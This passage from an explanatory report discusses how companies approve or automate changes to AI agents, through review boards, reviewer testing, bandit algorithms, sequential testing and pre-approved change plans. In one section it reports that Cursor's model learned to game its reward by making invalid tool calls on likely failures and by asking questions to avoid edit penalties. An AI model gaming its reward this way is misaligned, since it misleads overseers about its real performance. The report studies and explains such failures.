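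DORA also found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes an earlier finding from the same line of research that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery but not with the failure rate.

DORA writes that heavy approval processes "negatively impact" performance, but its data can't show causation because the survey took place at one point in time and can't establish whether the approvals or the poor performance came first. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals in response to failed releases, which would produce the same correlation. Two of the four performance measures are about speed, so a week's wait for a committee lowers a team's score almost by definition.

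The sample has limits too. DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and referrals, and only about 12% of respondents, roughly 120 people, were in the lowest group. The link between approval and performance also met a weaker standard of statistical significance (p < 0.05) than most links in DORA's model (p < 0.001).

The failure rate is the most troubling result for supporters of change boards, because boards exist mainly to prevent failures. But companies with fragile systems may have more failures and also be more likely to have a board, so a board that prevented some failures could still look useless.

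*Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. As on the support dashboard, difficulty confounds this comparison, because firms send their boards the hardest changes.

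Emergency changes, which get a quicker review, caused new incidents only 1.5% of the time. The FCA suggests this could be because an incident was already open for the fault being fixed. It also found that firms making smaller, more frequent changes had fewer failures, though this is also an association.

Under the support company's labelling rules, these findings could justify a trial of lighter review, but they couldn't justify abolishing it.

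### What an effective reviewer needs

A reviewer can stop a bad change only if they have the information, time and skill to find what is wrong with it, they are free to reject it, and their rejection blocks the release.

Whether a reviewer sees the problem depends partly on what the ticket shows. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can look ineffective when the interface hid the evidence they needed. For a threshold change, the support company could show the approver the average ratings and a sample of the chats that the change would move, including the customers' messages and how each chat ended.

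The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers need a manageable caseload, adequate training, and enough authority and independence to challenge a decision. Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills. For instance, the head of customer service could personally answer a few chats every month.

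A reviewer's freedom to refuse a change depends on incentives as well as job title. A manager whose bonus rises with the ratings has a reason to approve any change that raises them. Doubts are also easy to overrule when the numbers look good, as when OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update despite testers' unease.

Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change, from an effective gate, which stops a rejected change. The support company has an effective gate because its release system installs only versions with an approved ticket. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* that the regulator's draft guidance requires meaningful review to happen while the decision can still change, and to happen every time, not just in spot checks. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*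 gives an example that falls short, a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score. These rules concern decisions about individual people, but they are sensible tests for policy changes too.

Meeting all these conditions still doesn't guarantee good decisions. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. The company therefore needs to measure whether its reviewers catch faults.

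### Peers, independent reviewers and committees

The choice of reviewer involves a compromise between understanding a change and being independent of the people who proposed it.

| | Peer on the same team | Independent reviewer | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the change | Usually detailed | Depends on their background | Often limited |
| Independence | Low, because peers share goals and assumptions | High, if they report to someone else | Depends on the members |
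| Speed | Fast | Slower | Slowest, if it has to wait for a meeting |
| Best use | Finding mistakes in a prompt, query or test | Judging whether the evidence and metric justify the change | Settling conflicts between departments |

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends peer review backed by automated tests for individual changes. It recommends committees for coordinating teams and for business decisions such as trading speed against risk, because committee members may be too far from a change to understand its effects. Peer review also satisfies a common regulatory requirement that nobody approve their own change. The FCA, however, describes manual testing and peer review as prone to human error. Neither organisation compared the three kinds of reviewer on the same changes, and their evidence comes from ordinary software, not agents.

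For its second ticket, the support company could ask another analyst to check the query and the arithmetic, and the head of customer service to decide whether the company wants the change. A committee would be useful only for changes such as new refund rules, which also affect the finance and legal departments.

A second reviewer helps most when they look for different things than the first. If two reviewers each miss half of all faults, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss a quarter. But if both rely on the same summary and it leaves out a fault, both will miss it.

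### Measuring the reviewer

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch harmful changes. Suppose that three of every 100 proposed changes are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those three has the same 3% refusal rate as one who refuses three at random, but the second reviewer catches only 3% of the harmful changes on average.

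Time per review can reveal the most careless reviews, because nobody can read a ten-field ticket in 15 seconds. A long review time doesn't show that the reviewer was careful, since they may have left the ticket open for an hour during a break. A falling refusal rate is also worth investigating, since it could mean that proposals are improving or that reviewers are paying less attention.

Planting faulty changes is a more direct test. The company could submit a ticket that compares ratings from two versions of the satisfaction question, or one that claims an improvement although the 95% interval includes zero. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. The release system has to block the planted change even if the reviewer approves it.

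A company with few tickets will learn slowly from planted faults. If its reviewers catch 10 of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. With around 30 real tickets a year, 20 planted faults would also take up a lot of the reviewers' time. An occasional exercise with old tickets may be more practical, though reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

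The company should also measure how often reviewers refuse good changes. Suppose a bad change loses 52 satisfied customers a week, as ending handovers would, and a good one gains eight, as the new routing should. If reviewers catch half of the bad changes and wrongly refuse a tenth of the good ones, review is worthwhile when more than about 3% of proposals are bad, ignoring staff time. If they catch only 13.6% of the bad changes, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about 10%.

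Wrongful refusals are hard to see because a refused change produces no results. The ICO recommends logging refusals with the reasons. Such a log would let the company pick a few refused changes each year and test them.

### Automating what people keep approving

In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose moving approval steps out of individual agents and into a shared service. This would let a company apply the same rules to all its agents and study its reviewers' decisions. They suggest that repeated approvals of similar actions "may indicate" that software can safely make those decisions, while frequent overrides may point to a need for tighter limits.

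Removing review because the approval rate is high would base a policy change on an associational metric. The approval rate under review can't predict what would happen without it. Reviewers may approve most requests because the actions are safe or because they have stopped reading the requests. Review may also improve what people submit. If analysts check their tickets carefully because they expect questions, the approval rate will be high, but the quality of the tickets could fall once nobody asks any.

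Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they respond to agents' requests. How closely people checked depended on time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. An approval given in a rush before a deadline may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person would accept with more time. The study relies on participants' accounts of their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, which would make refusals more informative.

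Cheng and Cheng propose keeping people involved in high-risk or uncertain decisions and monitoring outcomes as well as approvals, but they report no test of whether repeated approval predicts safety. A company could test this on a frequent, low-risk action, such as small refunds, by letting a random half through without review and comparing how many in each half broke the rules. Detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 refunds per group.

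Anthropic had better evidence than an approval rate to justify reducing human review. It measured how often people caught dangerous commands and compared their performance with that of the classifier that would replace them. It concluded that the existing check was weak, not that the commands were safe. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those using manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

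The refund experiment wouldn't work for policy changes, because at 30 tickets a year the support company would need more than 150 years to collect enough tickets. It would have to judge its reviewers by whether they catch planted faults. It could reduce their workload by approving some narrow classes of change in advance.

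## Changes that can be approved in advance

Causal evidence and human approval solve different problems, and a company can have either without the other. A manager who lowers the threshold because of the 18.3-point dashboard gap approves the change without causal evidence. If a program assigns chats at random, compares the results and applies the better option, there is causal evidence for the change, but nobody has approved it.

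Each week, the Monday job could take the chats scoring within 0.05 of the threshold, randomly assign each one to staff or the agent with equal probability, and compare the ratings of those chats alone. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, staff average 4 at every score and the agent's rating is 1 + 4 × the score. At a threshold of 0.60, the tested chats would average 4 with staff and 3.4 with the agent. With *k* still at 0.1, the job would raise the threshold to 0.66, then to 0.70 and 0.72, and settle at 0.75, the best threshold if only ratings count. The original job lowered the threshold and stopped at 0.50.

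Randomised results are still noisy. If 1,000 chats arrive in a week, about 100 fall inside the test, 50 on each side. Suppose every customer leaves a rating and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured gap has a standard error of 0.2 points, so chance alone typically moves the threshold by 0.02 a week. The ratings also don't show whether staff can cope with three-quarters of all chats. The company can deal with both problems by deciding in advance how far and how fast the job may move the threshold, in effect approving a whole set of changes at once.

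### How a bandit algorithm works

An ordinary A/B test usually keeps the same split of customers until it ends. A bandit algorithm changes the split as results arrive, sending more customers to the options that are doing well while still sending some to the others.

Thompson sampling is a common version. For each option, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for the true success rate. If the algorithm starts with no information, an option with *s* successes and *f* failures has a Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1) distribution, which narrows as results accumulate. When a customer arrives, the algorithm draws a random number from each distribution, uses the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution when the result comes in.

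Suppose that, for damaged goods, refunds have satisfied 750 of 1,000 customers and replacements have satisfied 14 of the first 20. Under the rule described earlier, the agent would permanently stop offering replacements. Under Thompson sampling, the next customer still has about a 26% chance of getting one, because 20 results leave the replacement satisfaction rate uncertain. If replacements have later satisfied 160 of 200 customers in total, that chance rises to about 93%.

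The algorithm should log the probability behind every choice. Analysts need these probabilities for off-policy evaluation, and also to read the results correctly when the mix of customers changes. Suppose a bandit compares two prompts, and a product recall brings in many unhappy customers in the second week:

| | Satisfied with prompt A | Satisfied with prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
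| Week 2, after the recall | 50 of 100 (50%) | 495 of 900 (55%) |
| Both weeks | 450 of 600 (75%) | 920 of 1,400 (65.7%) |

Prompt B is 5 points better than Prompt A in each week but looks 9 points worse overall, because the bandit had already moved most customers to B when the recall began. Weighting each result by its recorded probability gives 65% for A and 70% for B, which restores the 5-point lead.

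Any flaw in the metric also skews a bandit's choices, so the bandit would soon refund almost everyone if it had that option. Ratings arrive within minutes, while a customer's decision never to return may take months to show up, so the algorithm will favour options whose benefits come quickly.

The algorithm can also miss rare harms. If an option causes a serious problem in one chat out of 1,000, there is an 82% chance that the first 200 chats contain no such problem. The algorithm has to give an option to customers to learn that the option is harmful, so the company should include only options it would be willing to give to anyone in the test.

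### Checking a test before it ends

An automated test can check its results every hour and stop as soon as the new version is significantly ahead. Stopping this way makes false promotions, in which a new version replaces the old one without being better, much more common. A test at the 5% level keeps its 5% error rate only if someone checks the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Each extra check adds another chance that random variation will produce a significant result.

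Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, measured the effect of stopping a comparison at the first significant result. In the loop studied, an AI agent trains software that controls robots and decides whether each new version should replace the current best. Yu simulated 200,000 comparisons in which the new version was no better than the old one. The program checked the results with a standard paired test after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and promoted the new version if any check was significant. This happened in 16.1% of the comparisons.

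Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone checks the results. One type works like a series of bets. The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and runs both versions on the same cases. Whenever only one version succeeds, the program bets a fifth of its money on the new version, so the total is multiplied by 1.2 if the new version succeeded and by 0.8 if the old one did. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair and, by Ville's inequality, the money has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units. The program can therefore promote the new version the first time the money reaches 20. If the new version wins 60% of the cases where only one version succeeds, it takes about 150 such cases to reach 20 units.

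In Yu's simulations, a betting test falsely promoted a new version 0.3% of the time, and another anytime-valid test did so 0.7% of the time. When the new version was 8 points better, the betting test detected the improvement 61% of the time, using 920 trials on average, and the other test detected it 86% of the time, using 700. A simpler rule, which required a 12-point lead after 100 trials, detected it only 31% of the time.

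These guarantees depend on fair pairing. When random disturbances affected only one of the two versions, false promotions rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%, even with the betting test. In a live test, this could happen if the new prompt ran on its own slow server, because the test would then be comparing servers as well as prompts.

### Avoiding bad changes and finding good ones

Yu argues that the operator can leave the robot loop unattended because it rarely promotes a version by mistake, not because it chooses better than a person would. In one experiment, the loop chose among eight successive versions from a single training run. The last version succeeded on 60.0% of held-out trials, so taking it without any tests would have been better than using the loop, whose choices averaged 53.9% with the betting test and 50.0% with the strictest rule. The strictest rule made only 0.001 false promotions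 per run.

The loop did badly because its selection tasks favoured different versions from the held-out tasks. Yu notes that a run that keeps improving is the easiest case for taking the last version, and that a run that gets worse towards the end would probably reverse the result. All the experiments took place in simulation, but they still show why a company shouldn't judge a gate by its false promotions alone, since a gate that rejected every change would have none.

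Alzahrani (2026), in *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, tested a similar gate on changes to the design of an agent system. In a simulated investment firm, software proposed changes such as adding a specialist agent or altering how the agents communicate. The candidates and the current design then ran on the same market data. The gate promoted the best candidate only if its average gain, minus a penalty for uncertainty, was above 0.02:

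penalty = √(2 × variance of the gain × ln(2 × number of candidates / 0.05) / number of independent blocks of data)

With eight candidates, a variance of 0.00018 and 5.8 effective blocks, the penalty is 0.019. A candidate with an average gain of 0.045 would score 0.026 and pass. With only one candidate, the penalty would be 0.015. It is larger with eight because the best of eight is more likely to have been lucky.

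The gate made false promotions in 3.4% of 2,112 decisions, and in 4.8% in a rerun that removed overlaps between successive test periods. When it did not adjust for the number of candidates, the rate was 8.4%. The gate's false promotion rate stayed between 3.2% and 3.5% whichever method proposed the changes, although better proposals led to better designs. This suggests a company could replace the model that drafts its changes without weakening the gate, at least while the gate's scoring remains sound.

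Most of these mistakes did little damage, because "false" here included gains too small to justify a change. Only 0.4% of decisions made the tested score worse. But 11.4% of the 96 simulated histories contained at least one false promotion. Together with the overall rate, this implies about 72 false promotions in roughly 11 histories, so the gate made repeated errors in some of them. A limit on errors per decision therefore doesn't prevent errors from accumulating at one company.

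Alzahrani also tried scoring designs on financial returns alone, ignoring risk, and the gap between their performance in a simulated canary release and after full deployment kept growing. The benchmark was Alzahrani's own, and the formula is not a proven statistical guarantee, so the error rates may not hold elsewhere.

### Automated loops in real products

The strongest commercial case for automation comes from *AgentX*, a system that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou uses to improve its recommendations. In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live A/B test and 10 qualified for full release. Kuaishou reports that changes to its main feed raised the time people spent on the app by a cumulative 0.561%, and that changes to local services brought in more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

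| Per week | One copy of AgentX | One engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Changes that qualified for release | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Gain in time spent on the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of ideas that qualified | 2.7% | 5.1% |

Engineers' ideas were almost twice as likely to succeed, but AgentX tested so many more that it produced 3.7 times the gain. The comparison was not randomised, and the engineers may have worked on different problems. Some of the ten successes could also be luck. If none of the 100 tested changes had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still show about 2.5 significant improvements, though AgentX also requires a minimum effect size, which should reduce that number. Time spent on the app is also a proxy, and people can spend longer on it without being glad they did.

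People still reviewed ideas in this loop, and they decided what to do with a change when a guard metric declined moderately. The system could alter only parameters on an approved list, and each change began with a small share of traffic. AgentX is therefore evidence for automation within these limits. Its main obstacle was access to the live system, since 64.7% of rejected ideas needed a parameter that another experiment was using or had reserved. A company that automates its proposals may produce more of them than it can test.

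*AgentX* also restricts how it changes its own prompts. It edits one agent's instructions at a time, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the edit only if the score rises by enough and safety checks pass. In one case, the score rose from 75% to 98% over five rounds, but the system generated new tasks and scoring criteria each round, so the difference doesn't reliably measure improvement. In another case, an AI judge misdiagnosed a failure, and the resulting edit lowered a score from 3.67 to 1.80. The system can reject such edits because it compares both versions on the same tasks.

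The travel company Trip.com automated the search for improvements to its search-ranking model but left their release to the normal process. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes AI agents that proposed changes, wrote the code, trained each version and decided whether to keep it. Three language models voted on the most important decisions, and a scientist settled disagreements about direction.

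The loop's score was the average of six AUC measures. AUC is roughly the chance that the model ranks a result a customer chose above one they didn't. A version designed by people had raised AUC by 0.00118 in about a month. The loop added 0.00083 in about a week, using about eleven times as much computing. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller steps could be noise. The release process later tested these changes together with others, so their separate effect on customers is unknown.

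Wu and Hsieh say the loop could run without a person approving every step because it had this single, checkable score. But some faulty code raised the score, for example by accidentally making the model larger. An offline score can't reliably catch this mistake, because the larger model may predict better but be too slow or expensive to use. The team therefore kept notes on each version so people could audit the code. The scientist also continued to steer the work, because the agents tended to favour quick gains and sometimes wasted computing on poor ideas.

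Cursor's loop goes further, because it changes a model's weights as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain what caused the two reward problems mentioned earlier. At first, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model received no penalty for these failures and learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This is selection, because the worst results never reached the metric. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

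The other problem came from a reward based partly on the model's edits. Asking a question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code, so the model asked more questions and edited less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to spot with real users than in a simulation, and that each one works like a bug report. That is plausible when users complain or someone is tracking the right number. In both cases, though, people had to repair the metric because the loop could not.

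Cursor's speed also depends on quick feedback. Users currently respond to a suggested edit within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and people to check on them less often. If feedback took ten hours, Cursor could release two new versions before learning how the first had done. It might then need to take smaller steps or release less often.

### When failures don't show what to change

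Many loops revise a prompt after the agent fails at a task, on the assumption that the failure contains a lesson. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) tested this assumption in a setting where an agent encountered each task only once. The agent recorded lessons in a playbook, and Hu tried to make the software that wrote the playbook learn from experience too.

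Neither of two such versions reliably beat the simpler method it built on. With a smaller model, one version wrote a much longer playbook and did worse. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, even the simpler method did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing.

Hu then examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also had evidence of a fault in the agent. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, these figures don't measure how common such faults are across the benchmark. They do illustrate how a feedback loop could change an agent in response to a failure the agent didn't cause. If the support company's payment system rejects a valid refund, rewriting the agent's prompt won't fix the payment system, and the new instruction could make the agent handle later refunds worse.

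Sometimes it is better to change the tools than the agent. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Netflix that uses past traces to improve tools' descriptions and code while leaving the agents unchanged. The system completed more tasks than strong alternatives on airline and telecom benchmarks, at lower cost, and the telecom gain was statistically significant. It did this work offline, which gives a company time to test each change. But many agents may share one tool, so a small edit to its description can affect many more agents than an edit to one agent's prompt.

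### Approval in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. When a maker applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and after approval the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application for each one.

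The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Under the 2024 edition, the method should cover data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures, and the assessment should weigh benefits against risks. Its examples include software for monitoring patients and for adjusting ventilators. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that meets the law.

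According to FDA Law Blog (2025), a plan should contain only a "limited number" of changes, described precisely enough to test. It should also state whether each change is manual or automatic, when it will happen and how many of the devices in use will receive it. The regulator therefore treats automation as one feature of a change that it can review beforehand. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that even with a plan, some modifications still require a new submission.

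Few manufacturers have used this option. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had an approved plan. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a method, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The researchers couldn't say why more manufacturers hadn't used the option. One possible reason is that useful changes are hard to describe precisely before knowing what will go wrong.

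The European Union's AI Act also covers feedback loops, in Article 15(4), and changes that a provider has planned by the time of a system's first assessment. These provisions apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Neither they nor the FDA's guidance would normally apply to an online shop's support agent, or to most agents that write code or choose advertisements. The FDA's rules could apply to an agent that helps set a ventilator if its software counts as part of a medical device.

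### A plan for the support company

The support company can borrow the FDA's structure even though no regulator requires it to. For the handover threshold, the plan could be:

- **Changes:** The job may set the threshold anywhere from 0.55 to 0.70, moving it by no more than 0.02 a week.
- **Method:** Each change must rest on that week's random test of chats near the threshold. If fewer than 80 chats have ratings, the threshold stays where it is.
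- **Effects:** Queues may lengthen when the threshold rises, and more problems may go unsolved when it falls. The job stops and alerts the head of support if the average wait exceeds five minutes or if repeat contacts rise by a tenth.
- **Expiry:** The plan lapses after six months, or earlier if the company changes the model, the prompt or the satisfaction question.

The head of customer service approves this plan once, through an ordinary ticket. The release system then accepts a new threshold only if it falls within the range and comes with a valid test. In the evenly spread example, the job would reach 0.70 after five weeks and stop, although 0.75 would get higher ratings. Raising the threshold further would need a new ticket, in which someone could weigh the higher ratings against the extra work for staff.

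The weekly limit doesn't make the evidence stronger. A standard error of 0.2 rating points is still large, so some weekly moves will be mistakes. The plan keeps those mistakes small and easy to undo, and the next week's test can correct them.

### Which changes to automate

The table below combines the evidence and rules above and applies them to the support company. No study has tested it as a whole.

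| Change | Reversibility | Reach | Evidence | Possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two approved greetings | Immediate | Every chat, but only the first line | Randomised and quick | Mild annoyance | Automatic |
| Adjust the delay before retrying a failed order lookup | Immediate | One tool | Randomised, with many results a day | Slightly slower replies | Automatic |
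| Move the handover threshold | Immediate, though a queue takes time to clear | Chats near the threshold | Weekly random test, but noisy | Long waits or unsolved problems | Automatic within limits |
| Choose a refund or a replacement for cheap damaged goods | The company can stop, but can't easily recover the money | Some customers | Randomised, though repeat purchases take months to measure | Wasted money, up to a fixed budget | Automatic within limits |
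| Rewrite the agent's prompt | The company can restore the text but can't undo the agent's actions | Every chat | Offline tests and a canary release | Hard to predict | Individually approved |
| Edit a tool that several agents share | Usually quick | Every agent that uses the tool | Tests may not cover every agent | Failures in several services | Individually approved |
| Let the agent issue large refunds | The company may never recover the money | Few customers | Fraud may be too rare to appear in a test | Large losses | Individually approved |
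| Change the metric, or the limits on an automatic loop | Quick, once someone notices a problem | Every later automatic change | The old metric can't show whether the new one is better | Errors that no dashboard shows | Individually approved |

The company should usually treat a change according to its least favourable entry. For example, a new permission to issue large refunds may affect few customers, but a person should still approve it because the losses could be large and permanent. The categories also depend on the company. A hospital might require approval for a new greeting that could discourage patients from describing an emergency.

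A change can move to a less strict category when the company has better evidence or a more reliable way to reverse it. A record without incidents is weak grounds for the move, because even if 30 prompt changes in a row cause no serious harm, the true rate of harmful changes could still be almost 10%. By then the support company would have used about a year's worth of tests.
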